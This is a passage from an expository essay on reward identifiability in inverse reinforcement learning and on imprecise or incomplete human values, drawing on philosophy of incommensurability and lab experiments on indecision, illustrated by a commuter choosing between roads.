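A known deadline can sometimes replace a second demonstrator. Cao and colleagues show that one person's behaviour can identify the reward up to a constant if the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the final state's value, and the person's actions can lead through a sufficiently varied set of states. The person faces the same rewards with different amounts of time left, which helps the observer separate immediate rewards from later ones.

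If the reward may change over time, the ambiguity arises at every step. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) reduce it by looking for an explanation in which the reward changes as few times as possible, and give a fast, exact algorithm for finding one. This approach would suit a commuter whose priorities changed once, on a doctor's advice, but not one whose priorities drifted gradually.

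### What different kinds of evidence leave open

People can supply other evidence besides their actions, such as judgments about which of two journeys was better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined in a single environment, given unlimited data that really do come from the assumed process. These are some of their results:

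| Evidence | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps exactly those actions optimal |
| The policy of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping and redistribution between outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for steps nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories and parts of them | Only rewards for impossible steps |
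| Errorless comparisons of trajectories and parts of them | The scale, rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

"Redistribution between outcomes" arises when the reward may depend on where an action leads. If the motorway is jammed on some mornings, an observer who sees only the choice of road can infer the average reward of taking the motorway, but not the separate rewards for jammed and clear mornings.

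Noisy comparisons reveal more than errorless ones, which show only the order of two options. The rate of mistakes also shows how close the options are, as with the commuter's 73%. But Skalse and colleagues stress that this advantage depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on having unlimited data. Someone whose mistakes follow another pattern may not reveal the size of the gaps between options at all.

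Combining two kinds of evidence helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. But Skalse and colleagues found that most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities in a single environment. They suggest that observing people in several environments may reduce these ambiguities.

### When the ambiguity matters

We don't need to know which reward is true if every reward that fits the evidence would lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of evidence are enough to compute an optimal policy in the environment where the observer collected them. Errorless comparisons are an exception when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we know that a commuter prefers a clear motorway to the lane, and the lane to a jammed motorway. We still can't tell whether they should risk the motorway when there is a 30% chance of a jam, because that depends on how strong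 each preference is.

Ranking all the policies requires more information than finding the best one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a noisily rational person's policy determines the whole ranking in the same environment. Errorless behaviour is guaranteed to determine it only if there is a single state with two actions, as in the original commuter example. Adding the improved motorway as a third road removes the guarantee. A commuter with w = 0.48 and one with w = 0.6 would both take the improved motorway, but if it closed, the first would switch to the lane and the second to the old motorway.

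None of the guarantees hold when a machine uses the inferred reward in a different environment. Suppose the motorway has a 10% chance of a jam and is worth 5 points on average. One reward that fits gives 5 points whether or not there is a jam. Another gives 9,005 points for a jam and −995 for a clear road, which also averages 5. If roadworks raise the chance of a jam to 11%, the motorway is still worth 5 points under the first reward but 105 under the second.

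Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. They measure how differently two reward functions rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rankings. If the transition probabilities change at all, some of the reward functions that fit the original behaviour will rank policies in opposite orders, a difference of 1. The same holds for any change in the discount factor, provided that actions affect what happens next. A machine that had learned the shaped village reward and used it with γ = 0.5 would make detours for something the commuter never enjoyed.

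These are worst cases. A sensible prior would make a reward of 9,005 points for a traffic jam very unlikely. But only the prior would distinguish the two rewards, because the recorded behaviour fits both equally well. Requiring the reward to depend only on the state and action rules out redistribution between outcomes, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the shaping term in Cao's formula then contains the old transition probabilities and no longer cancels when the probabilities change.

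A stronger restriction is to make the reward depend only on the state, as Justin Fu and colleagues did for the robot that learned to crawl on two legs. Cao and colleagues work out when the expert's behaviour then identifies the reward up to a constant. Suppose each action has only one possible outcome, and call two states linked if different actions from the same state lead to them. Then a chain of links must join every pair of states. But there may be no reward of this form that explains the behaviour. For instance, a commuter who enjoys overtaking cares about actions as well as places.

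### The feasible reward set

An observer can keep the whole set of reward functions consistent with the behaviour instead of trying to single out one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this the feasible set, a term they take from earlier work by Metelli and colleagues. They treat each piece of evidence as a constraint. If a policy is optimal, no other policy can do better under the true reward. If someone prefers one trajectory to another, the true reward must give the preferred one at least as high a total. The feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy every constraint, so new evidence can only shrink it or leave it unchanged.

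The commuter's errorless choice of the motorway over the lane leaves every weight from 0.5 to 1 in the set. Suppose that w is really 0.7 and that two new roads open:

- **A ring road with scores of (6, 5).** Its reward is 5 + w, so the motorway is better if w is above 0.6. The commuter stays on the motorway, which narrows the set to weights from 0.6 to 1.
- **A tree-lined bypass with scores of (6, 10).** Its reward is 10 − 4w, so it beats the motorway if w is below 0.8. The commuter switches to the bypass, which leaves weights from 0.6 to 0.8.

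An observer who could design the roads would learn even more about w. Starting from the range 0.5 to 1, they could build each new road so that the commuter's choice halved the remaining range. Ten such choices would narrow w to a range about 0.0005 wide.

Noisy choices narrow the possibilities more gradually. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the estimated weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so quadrupling n halves the error. They also show that no method can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor when each action has only one possible outcome and some reward in the chosen family explains the behaviour. However, their measure counts an error in a weight only to the extent that the weight affects behaviour. An error in the weight the commuter gives to traffic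 near schools would not count, because that concern never affects the choice between the motorway and the lane.

The feasible reward set describes what the observer doesn't know about the reward. The commuter with w = 0.7 trades off speed against quiet exactly, even when the observer knows only that w lies between 0.5 and 1. An imprecise commuter would accept any w in a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6, and this range is a permissible reward set. It describes the commuter's own values, so it need not shrink however many roads the observer builds.

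### Choosing one reward from the set

There is no agreed way to choose one reward from the feasible set. Shehab and colleagues note that researchers often choose based on the intended use or a rule of thumb, such as picking the reward with the widest margin or the highest likelihood.

Lazzati and Metelli object that most methods in effect pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and then act as if it were true. Nothing guarantees that this is a good choice, and the methods don't estimate how much loss it could cause. They propose starting from the intended use, finding the greatest loss each possible output could cause under any reward in the set, and choosing the output for which this loss is smallest. They plan for the worst case because they know only that the true reward is in the set, not how probable each reward is.

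The remaining worst-case loss measures how adequate the evidence is for a particular purpose. Suppose we know only that w is between 0.5 and 1. This is enough to choose between the motorway and the lane, because the motorway is at least as good for every weight in the range, so the worst-case loss is zero. If we instead want to estimate how much better the motorway is, the gap is 10w − 5, which could be anything from 0 to 5. The safest estimate is 2.5, which could be wrong by as much as 2.5. If that error is too large, we can only collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

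When the aim is to output a reward function, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error may lie outside the feasible set. If the evidence had ruled out every weight except 0.2 and 0.8, that estimate would be 0.5. It would certainly be wrong, but it would be a reasonable hedge because the observer doesn't know which of the two weights is the commuter's true one.

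## What does it mean for values to be imprecise or incomplete?

The commuter with imprecise values accepts any weight on speed from 0.4 to 0.6. They have nothing more to learn about either road, but they still can't say whether the motorway or the lane is better. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, though usage varies. Joseph Raz, whose 1986 book shaped the modern debate, used "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Ruth Chang reserves "incommensurable" for options whose value no common unit can measure.

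The same difficulty arises in much more serious choices. In *Value Incommensurability*, Andersson and Herlitz give the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student in wartime France, who could stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French. They argue that neither further study nor expert advice would show the student which duty mattered more, so his problem was not a lack of knowledge.

### The small improvement test

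Someone who can't rank two options may think they are equally good. Raz's test for this is to improve one of them slightly. If the options were equally good, any improvement would make that one better than the other. So if the improved option is still not better, the two were not equally good.

The improved motorway is a little faster and no quieter than the original, so it is better at every weight in the commuter's range. But it beats the lane only when w is above 5/11 (about 0.455), and the lane is still better at w = 0.4. The commuter can't rank this pair either, so the original motorway and the lane were not equally good. For a commuter with a precise weight of w = 0.5, however, the two original roads tie at 5.0, and the improvement breaks the tie.

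A large enough improvement makes the motorway better. If its speed score is s and its quiet score stays at 2, it beats the lane when (s + 2)w > 5. This holds at every weight w from 0.4 to 0.6 if s is above 10.5, and at none of them if s is below about 6.3. Between those scores, the two roads are incommensurable. For the precise commuter, this range shrinks to a single point, s = 8.

*Incommensurable Values*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Raz's own example, a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. A slightly better legal career need not be better than the musical one. Duncan Luce had published a version of this argument for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

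The test requires the judgment that neither option is better, and being unable to tell which is better isn't enough. An observer who knew only that a precise commuter's w lay between 0.4 and 0.6 couldn't rank the motorway and the lane before or after the improvement. The test therefore rules out a recognised tie but not ignorance.

### Preferences without completeness

No single reward function can represent the imprecise commuter's preferences, because it would have to give the two roads either equal or different numbers, and neither would be accurate.

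Completeness is the axiom of utility theory that a rational person can compare every pair of lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Robert Aumann's 1962 remark that completeness is "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms. Aumann thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, describes real life inaccurately, but he also doubted that rationality requires it.

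Aumann dropped completeness from utility theory and showed that some utility function u still gives u(p) > u(q) whenever a person prefers lottery p to lottery q. Here u gives each outcome a number, and u(p) is the average of those numbers over the possible results of p. But u(p) can also be greater than u(q) when the person doesn't prefer p. With w = 0.55, for instance, the motorway gets 5.3 and the lane 4.8, although the imprecise commuter doesn't prefer the motorway.

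Recovering the preferences exactly takes a set of functions. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that

p is at least as good as q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in U

Their theorem still assumes transitivity and the trivial requirement that every lottery be at least as good as itself. It also assumes independence, so mixing two lotteries with a third at the same odds doesn't change how they compare. The last assumption is a form of continuity. If each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, then the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. With completeness added, a single utility function is enough, as in standard utility theory.

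For the imprecise commuter, U contains one function for each weight w from 0.4 to 0.6. We can compare two roads by checking only the two ends of this range, because the difference between their rewards is linear in w. If one road has the higher reward at both ends, it also has the higher reward everywhere in between.

"At least as good" allows ties under some of the functions. A motorway with a speed score of exactly 10.5 ties with the lane at w = 0.4 and beats it at every higher weight, so it is better on this definition. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, works out which preferences fit a stricter rule that a better option must have a higher value under every function. The two roads would still be unranked under that rule because they tie at w = 0.4.

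The theorem also does not determine which functions belong in the set. The commuter with conflicting values puts a weight of 0.9 on speed as a parent and 0.1 as a patient. Their preferences between any two roads are the same as those of someone who accepts every weight from 0.1 to 0.9, because a road that scores higher at both ends of that range also scores higher at every weight in between. The two commuters differ when there are three roads. Suppose a new road scores 5.4 for both speed and quiet, so that its reward is 5.4 at every weight. At a weight of 0.5, the other two roads score 5.0, so the new road is best at a weight that the commuter with the whole range accepts. It is not best at either of the conflicted commuter's weights, since the lane is best for the patient and the motorway is best for the parent.

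### An objection about gambles

Lederman objects to how sets of utility functions treat risk. Suppose the commuter with weights from 0.4 to 0.6 usually takes an old road that scores 4.8 for both speed and quiet. They don't prefer the motorway to the old road, because it scores only 4.4 at w = 0.4, or the lane, because it scores only 4.6 at w = 0.6. But a coin toss between the motorway and the lane has an average reward of 4.5 + w, which lies between 4.9 and 5.1. Every function in the set ranks the toss above the old road, so the theorem implies that the commuter prefers the toss, even though they don't prefer either of its possible results to the old road.

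Lederman finds this implausible because the commuter will end up on one road or the other, never on the average of the two. The objection rests on Negative Dominance, the principle that someone can prefer one lottery to another only if they prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Under any plausible theory, everyone with complete preferences satisfies this principle. Lederman proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with independence when preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of options, given modest assumptions about how people value gambles on one feature at a time. One consistent theory keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence, but it can't represent preferences by sets of expected utilities.

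The natural reply is that the commuter would accept the toss at any acceptable weight. At w = 0.4, the chance of the lane makes up for the risk of the motorway, and at w = 0.6, the chance of the motorway makes up for the risk of the lane. This reply is persuasive if each weight is a complete and acceptable way of evaluating the options, but less so if the weights are only a mathematical device for recording which comparisons the commuter can make. The objection doesn't affect choices between roads whose outcomes are certain, but most decisions in an MDP involve some uncertainty.

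### What kind of gap is it?

Philosophers disagree about why two options can fail the test for equality. Much of their debate is about which option is better, while decision theorists ask which one a person prefers. The same explanations are available in both cases.

**Incomparability.** Raz held that no comparison holds between such options. He also argued that some relationships depend on refusing to compare. Someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month may be indignant at the offer, because being a companion partly means believing that companionship and money are incommensurable. Raz didn't conclude that companionship is worth more, because that would imply that people who choose the money act against reason. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in. The argument also doesn't fit the commuter, who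 is willing to trade speed for quiet and lacks only an exact rate.

Chang argues that the options are comparable because they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Her example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. If a small difference can never make comparable things incomparable, Michelangelo must be comparable with Mozart too.

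We could do the same to the motorway by lowering its speed score from 8 in steps of 0.1. At 6.4 it still beats the lane at w = 0.6, but at 6.3 the lane is better at every acceptable weight. On Chang's account, the roads are on a par before that step and the lane is better after it, and they are comparable throughout. The weak point is the assumption about small steps, since similar reasoning would show that removing grains one at a time never stops a heap of sand from being a heap.

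**Imprecise equality.** Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a prize. The second poet is slightly better than the first, yet neither poet is better or worse than the novelist. Parfit called each poet imprecisely equal to the novelist, and held that the imprecision would remain even if we knew all the facts and our concepts were not vague. Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, accepts that differences in value can have a size without units. Achieving a lifetime's goal improves a life far more than a gourmet meal does, but it would be absurd to say 9.23 units more. She argues, however, that imprecise equality isn't a kind of equality, and that Parfit should have accepted parity instead. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, object that Parfit's notion lacked structure.

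In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's book, John Broome argues that "better" is vague in the way that "redder" is. Some colours are definitely redder than a reddish orange, others definitely aren't, and some purples are borderline. Broome treats a vague word as a collection of precise meanings, or sharpenings, and counts a statement as definitely true if it is true on all of them. If each weight from 0.4 to 0.6 is a sharpening of "better road", it is definitely true that either the motorway is better, the lane is better or they are equally good, but none of the three is definitely true by itself.

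Broome originally argued that vagueness leaves no room for any other kind of incommensurability. He relied on a "collapsing principle": if the lane is definitely not better than the motorway, but it isn't definite that the motorway is not better than the lane, then the motorway is definitely better. If there were a range of motorway speeds at which neither road is better and they definitely aren't equal, the top of that range should be vague, because "better" is vague. At speeds around that boundary, the lane would definitely not be better, but it would be unclear whether the motorway was. By the principle, the motorway would already be definitely better at those speeds, so the boundary can't be vague. Broome concluded that no such range exists.

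Luke Elson found a counterexample to the principle, and Broome accepts it. Elson prefers holidays in large countries and doesn't otherwise care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is borderline. Ireland is definitely not a better destination than France, so the principle implies that France is definitely better than Ireland, and therefore definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

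Broome still thinks the principle may hold in ordinary cases. He also argues that vagueness best explains both what goes wrong when a series of choices leaves someone worse off and why comparisons within the unclear zone seem to come in degrees.

Chang replies that we can settle a vague question by decree but can't settle a hard choice that way. If a man is borderline bald, we may decide to call him bald, and that settles the question. If we decree that banking is a better career than interior design, the question remains open. She denies that this is only because careers matter so much, since a teacher who arbitrarily declares one child's finger painting more beautiful than another's hasn't settled which is more beautiful either. Similarly, a programmer who sets w to 0.5 has decided what a machine will do, but hasn't discovered how the commuter's roads compare.

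**Several permissible orderings.** Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, start from the idea that one option is better than another if people ought to prefer it. When options differ in several respects, people can often weigh those respects in more than one acceptable way, and each way gives a permissible ranking. One option is better than another if it is higher in every permissible ranking. If the rankings disagree about which of two options is higher, the options are incommensurable, and people may reasonably prefer either.

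This account also explains why some comparisons are closer than others, which Broome had counted in favour of vagueness. The original motorway beats the lane at half of the weights from 0.4 to 0.6, and the improved motorway beats it at about 73% of them. Hájek and Rabinowicz call an option "almost better" when it comes higher in nearly all permissible rankings. These proportions obey the same mathematics as probabilities, but the 73% isn't the chance that the improved motorway is better than the lane, because it definitely isn't better.

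Unlike "better", "almost better" isn't transitive. Hájek and Rabinowicz give an example with three permissible rankings of four options, listed from best to worst: 3, 2, 1, 4; then 2, 1, 4, 3; then 1, 4, 3, 2. Option 4 beats 3, option 3 beats 2, and option 2 beats 1, each in two of the three rankings, but option 1 beats option 4 in all three. With more options, the majorities can come as close to unanimity as we like.

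The epistemic view is that there is always a precise answer, even when we don't know it. The commuter would then have one true w, such as 0.5137, but be unable to find it by introspection, and the small improvement test would show only that the commuter is unsure. Cian Dorr, Jake Nebel and Jake Zuehl defend complete comparability differently, arguing that all comparatives in natural languages have it. Hájek and Rabinowicz reply that this may be true of existing languages without being true of every possible comparison. They imagine a society where standing depends only on place in the family tree, with ancestors standing higher than their descendants. Two cousins with different ancestors would have neither equal nor unequal standing, and nothing about this would be vague or unknown.

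That reply shows that incomplete comparisons are possible, but not that anyone's values are incomplete. The epistemic view may well be right about some hard choices, since people often discover what they want by thinking longer, but it is harder to believe about all of them. If the commuter would endorse either 0.5137 or 0.5138 on reflection, it isn't obvious what would make the first their true weight and the second a mistake. The opposing view has a similar difficulty at the ends of the range, because it would be odd if 0.4 were acceptable and 0.399 were not. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow for this by letting the set of permissible rankings have vague boundaries.

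### Two kinds of set

For learning what someone values, the main division is between the epistemic view and the other accounts. Hájek and Rabinowicz point out that a defender of vagueness could reinterpret their permissible rankings as sharpenings, and Rabinowicz had earlier defined parity as a relation in which people may reasonably prefer either option. The other accounts can therefore all use a permissible reward set, which contains every reward function that expresses an acceptable way of weighing the person's values. On the epistemic view, only the feasible reward set has more than one member.

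Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe the choice as one between "absence of knowledge" and "knowledge of absence". They think that either interpretation can be legitimate, depending on the setting. People can also disagree with each other or act inconsistently, and both can produce the same range of weights:

| Source of the range from 0.4 to 0.6 | What each weight represents | What could narrow the range |
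|---|---|---|
| Ignorance (feasible set) | A weight that might be the commuter's true one | More evidence |
| Imprecise values (permissible set) | An acceptable way for the commuter to weigh speed against quiet | A change in the commuter's values |
| Disagreement | The precise weight of one member of a group | Members changing their minds or leaving |
| Inconsistency | A weight that fits some of the commuter's choices but not others | Correcting mistakes or removing misleading influences |

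The same evidence has different implications for the two kinds of reward set. Cailloux and Destercke give the example of learning that neither of two other options is better than option a. If the person has a complete ranking without ties, a must be better than both. If their preferences may be incomplete, we can't draw that conclusion. Likewise, if a commuter with precise values makes no errors and takes the motorway instead of the lane, w must be at least 0.5. If the commuter's values are imprecise, at least one of their acceptable weights must be 0.5 or more, but 0.4 may be acceptable too.

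An observer can also be ignorant about values that are imprecise. They might know that the commuter accepts a range of weights but not where the range begins or ends. Each candidate is then a range, such as 0.4 to 0.6 or 0.3 to 0.7, and evidence can eliminate the wrong ones. An observer who learned everything would be left with one range, which would still contain many reward functions. Replacing that range with its midpoint would be a different kind of mistake from guessing a precise weight wrongly. The midpoint, 0.5, is an acceptable weight, but using it alone implies that the motorway and the lane are equally good and that the improved motorway is better than the lane, and the commuter accepts neither conclusion.

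Disagreement within a group can produce the same pattern even if every member has complete preferences. Nishimura and Ok (2023), in *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations*, distinguish a person's own indecision from a modeller's missing data and from conflict within a committee or family. They note that the Pareto ordering, the usual way to combine a group's preferences, keeps only the rankings that all members share. Suppose two colleagues share a car, one with w = 0.4 and the other with w = 0.6. As a pair, they can't rank the motorway against the lane, even after the motorway is improved. But each colleague has a firm preference and may think the other's is wrong, whereas the imprecise commuter accepts both weights.

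Inconsistency is harder to separate from imprecision, partly because authors define preference differently. Cailloux and Destercke require a preference to stay the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes in how the options are presented. By that definition, a person whose choices depend on the wording of a question has incomplete preferences. But a person with one exact weight can still choose inconsistently because they are forgetful or easily swayed, and a person with imprecise values can be consistent by choosing the same road every time.

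A person can have imprecise values and also make mistakes. A commuter who accepts weights from 0.4 to 0.6 makes no mistake by taking the motorway on Monday and the lane on Tuesday. But if the motorway's speed score rose to 12, it would be better than the lane at every weight they accept, and still taking the lane out of habit would be a mistake by their own values.

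## Can choices show that a person's values are incomplete?

Someone who takes the motorway instead of the lane may prefer it, think the two roads are equally good, or find them incommensurable and pick one because they have to get to work. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) adds that a person may start without a preference and form one by thinking harder, as when choosing Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. The booking looks the same in all four cases, so a machine trained on such records can't reliably learn what the traveller values.

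Danan (2005) points out in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness* that if a person's preferences are complete, choosing x over y shows that they like x at least as much as y. If their preferences are incomplete, they may have chosen x only because they had to choose something.

Economists in the revealed preference tradition of Paul Samuelson and John Hicks might reply that nothing measurable is missing. To them, a utility function is just a set of numbers that ranks options by a person's choices, and it implies nothing about what the person feels. If two explanations predict the same choices in every situation, observing choices cannot tell them apart. But Wang notes that this approach assumes completeness from the start, so it cannot represent incommensurable options even if they are common. The disagreement is also partly empirical, because people with precise values and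 people with imprecise values may choose differently in some situations.

### A precise estimate of an imprecise person

Suppose a commuter who accepts any weight on speed, w, from 0.4 to 0.6 takes the motorway on half of all mornings. Under the noisily rational model, even odds mean the two roads have the same reward, so 10w − 5 = 0. The inferred weight is then exactly 0.5, whatever the scale of the noise, which is more precise than the commuter's own values.

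The mistake matters once the motorway improves. At w = 0.5 the improved motorway is worth 5.5 and the lane 5.0, so if σ = 1 the fitted model predicts

P(improved motorway) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62

The imprecise commuter can't rank this pair of roads either. If they pick arbitrarily in such cases, they may still choose each road half the time. An observer would need about 130 mornings to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 62% from 50% at the usual 5% significance level.

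The observer might instead explain an even split by increasing σ. The commuter's choices between the original and improved motorways would test this explanation. The improved one is better at every acceptable weight, so the imprecise commuter always takes it, while a very noisy commuter would still take each about half the time. The observer can therefore distinguish imprecision from noise by considering several choices together, but not from the even split alone.

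### Patterns across choices

*Indifference or indecisiveness?* (Eliaz and Ok, 2006) develops a general theory of such patterns. It starts from the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference (WARP), a standard test of rational choice. Suppose we can see every road the commuter would be content to take, not just the one they take. WARP requires that if they are content with road x when road y is available, they must also be content with x whenever both are available and they are content with y.

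A commuter with w = 0.5 passes this test. They accept either of the original roads, but when the improved motorway opens, they accept only that. The imprecise commuter also accepts either original road, but fails the test because, when the improved motorway opens, they reject the old motorway and still accept the lane.

Eliaz and Ok replaced WARP with a weaker axiom. It lets a person reject an option as long as they accept at least one other option and never accept the rejected option when that other one is available. The imprecise commuter satisfies the axiom because they never accept the old motorway when the improved one is open. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains that choices satisfying this axiom can come from an incomplete preference.

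Observers rarely see every option that a person would accept. Even when they do, the list of acceptable options is ambiguous until they compare it with other such lists. Benavoli, Azzimonti and Piga (2023) note in *Learning Choice Functions with Gaussian Processes* that someone who selects two laptops from a range may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them.

*Towards Eliciting Weak or Incomplete Preferences in the Lab* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment designed to collect such lists. The 282 participants saw 50 menus of gift cards and could select as many options as they liked from each. At the end, each participant chose again from one randomly selected menu and received the card or cards they picked, plus some cash. They lost some of the cash if they chose something they had previously left out. Anyone who had selected the whole menu the first time got a random item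 from it, which discouraged people from selecting options they liked less. One group could also postpone a choice by answering "I'm not choosing now", at a smaller cost than changing their minds.

Gerasimou then found which of three models required discarding the fewest of each participant's choices. Ordinary utility maximisation fitted 35% of participants well. One of two models with incomplete preferences was a better fit for another 21%, and in nearly two thirds of these cases Gerasimou could separate indifference from indecision. None of the models fitted the remaining 44% well. The options were gift cards, so participants had no odds to be unsure about, and their indecision was more likely to reflect what they wanted.

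### Urns and coin tosses

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl (2015) devised a test that needs only one answer to each question. They offered students at Maastricht University a €15 prize for drawing a ball of their chosen colour from one of two urns. Each urn held 100 red and black balls, in unknown proportions in Urn B and known proportions in Urn A. The proportions in Urn A changed by five balls from one question to the next, so the chance of winning with it fell from 100% to zero over 21 questions. Each time, participants could choose an urn or answer "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a fair random device chose for them.

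The questions work like a series of small improvement tests. Someone who thinks Urn B has a 40% chance of winning might be indifferent when Urn A also has a 40% chance, but should prefer Urn A if its chance is 45% and Urn B if Urn A's chance is 35%. Under the standard theories, a person should therefore answer "indifferent" at most once. Someone who considers any chance from 33% to 47% reasonable for Urn B may give that answer three times, when Urn A's chance is 35%, 40% and 45%.

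Cettolin and Riedl recruited 55 students but excluded 20 from the main analysis for making plainly inferior choices, such as turning down a certain win. Of the other 35, 17 answered "indifferent" at least twice. Results were similar in the full sample. In a second experiment with 50 new students, a certain €7.50 replaced Urn B, and 90% of those analysed answered "indifferent" at most once, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the first result. In a third experiment, with 53 students, they raised Urn B's prize to €20. As the theory predicts, participants tended to answer "indifferent" when Urn A had a higher chance of winning than in the first experiment.

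But people may have wanted the random device to choose because they liked the gamble it created. Someone who distrusts unknown odds may prefer an even chance of getting either urn to getting Urn B for certain. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, added an experiment to separate the two explanations. Among people who showed the unusual pattern, about half behaved as if their preferences were incomplete and about a third as if they liked randomising, while the rest fitted both explanations. About half of all participants had shown the pattern, which suggests that roughly a quarter of all participants clearly had incomplete preferences.

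Even for that quarter, the incompleteness came from uncertainty about the odds, whereas the imprecise commuter isn't unsure of any facts.

### Letting people say they don't know

A more direct approach is to let people decline to choose. In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants pay a small amount to postpone a choice between a gamble and a certain sum. Cettolin and Riedl object that someone with complete preferences may also pay to keep their options open.

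Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, used an explicit answer instead. They recruited 639 people online to compare gambles that depended on whether an online dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. A gamble might pay $2 for a verb and $14 for anything else, for example. In one part of the experiment, participants had four possible answers:

- I rank Gamble 1 above Gamble 2
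- I rank Gamble 2 above Gamble 1
- I rank Gambles 1 and 2 exactly the same
- I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2

The other part repeated the same 50 comparisons with only the first two answers. To encourage honesty in the four-answer part, Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that a program would learn their tastes from their answers and use them to choose a gamble for them. The program would ignore any comparison that they said they couldn't rank.

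39% of participants said at least once that they didn't know how to rank two gambles. Those participants gave this answer an average of 3.3 times in 50, so it accounted for only about 3% of all comparisons. Nielsen and Rigotti think these figures probably understate how common incomplete preferences are, because gambles for small sums of money are among the simplest choices anyone could face.

Uncertainty about the odds explained little of this. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43% used the "don't know" answer at least once, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When Nielsen and Rigotti gave about 300 new participants the exact odds, 37% still used it. They conclude that the main cause was imprecise tastes, specifically an unsettled attitude to risk. Cettolin and Riedl found that the pattern almost disappeared once participants knew the odds, but the two results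 are hard to compare. Cettolin and Riedl offered only an "indifferent" answer and looked for people who used it repeatedly. Their known-odds questions also varied only the chance of winning, while Nielsen and Rigotti's gambles differed in two payments. Choosing between those gambles is more like choosing between two roads that differ in speed and quiet.

The forced part of the experiment produced many more intransitive choices, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. Nielsen and Rigotti attribute about a third of these to indifference and incompleteness. They draw on Michael Mandler's distinction between tastes, which may be incomplete but are transitive where they exist, and choices, which are complete only because people have to make them.

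Participants also reversed 14% of the firm preferences they had stated when other answers were available. Nielsen and Rigotti read these reversals as signs of incompleteness that people hadn't noticed, which they found in 95% of participants. That figure is weak evidence by itself, because someone with complete preferences who made random mistakes on only 6% of questions would have about a 95% chance of at least one reversal in 50 questions. Stronger evidence is that people reversed their answers most often on questions where others said they couldn't rank the gambles. But the reversals and the difficulty ranking could both occur because the two gambles were close in value.

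Other reversals depend on how researchers ask the question. Cailloux and Destercke count these as evidence of incompleteness and cite a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues about a polluted beach. One programme would clean it completely for $750,000 a year, and the other would clean it partly for $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48% favoured the complete clean-up. The researchers asked another 170 people to name a cost that would make the two programmes equally good, and only 12% of their answers implied a preference for the complete clean-up. If each person had one exact rate for trading cleanliness against money, both methods should have given the same result. But bias could have produced the same gap even in people who have an exact rate.

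Two related findings are evidence that some people's preferences are incomplete. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues, 2022) found that people chose more consistently when they could postpone a decision. Some participants departed from the standard model only by sometimes postponing, and for most of them a model with incomplete preferences fitted better than one with complete preferences. Gerasimou found a similar gain in consistency. However, this gain doesn't prove that anyone's preferences were incomplete, because people with complete but noisy preferences would also look more consistent if they could skip the closest comparisons.

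Outside the laboratory, researchers often know only how many people chose each option. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, developed a method for such data and applied it to the 2018 mid-term elections in Ohio. They give each option a lower and an upper utility, and a person may be unable to rank two options whose ranges overlap. For the imprecise commuter, the motorway's range is 4.4 to 5.6 and the lane's is 4.6 to 5.4. Beresteanu and Rigotti show that an instrumental variable, a factor that can influence choices without changing what people want, can reveal that not everyone has complete preferences. Suppose more commuters take the lane when a sign lists it first. If the order of names doesn't affect how much anyone likes the roads, some commuters probably had no firm preference. But the same shift could come from people who were indifferent or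 weren't paying attention.

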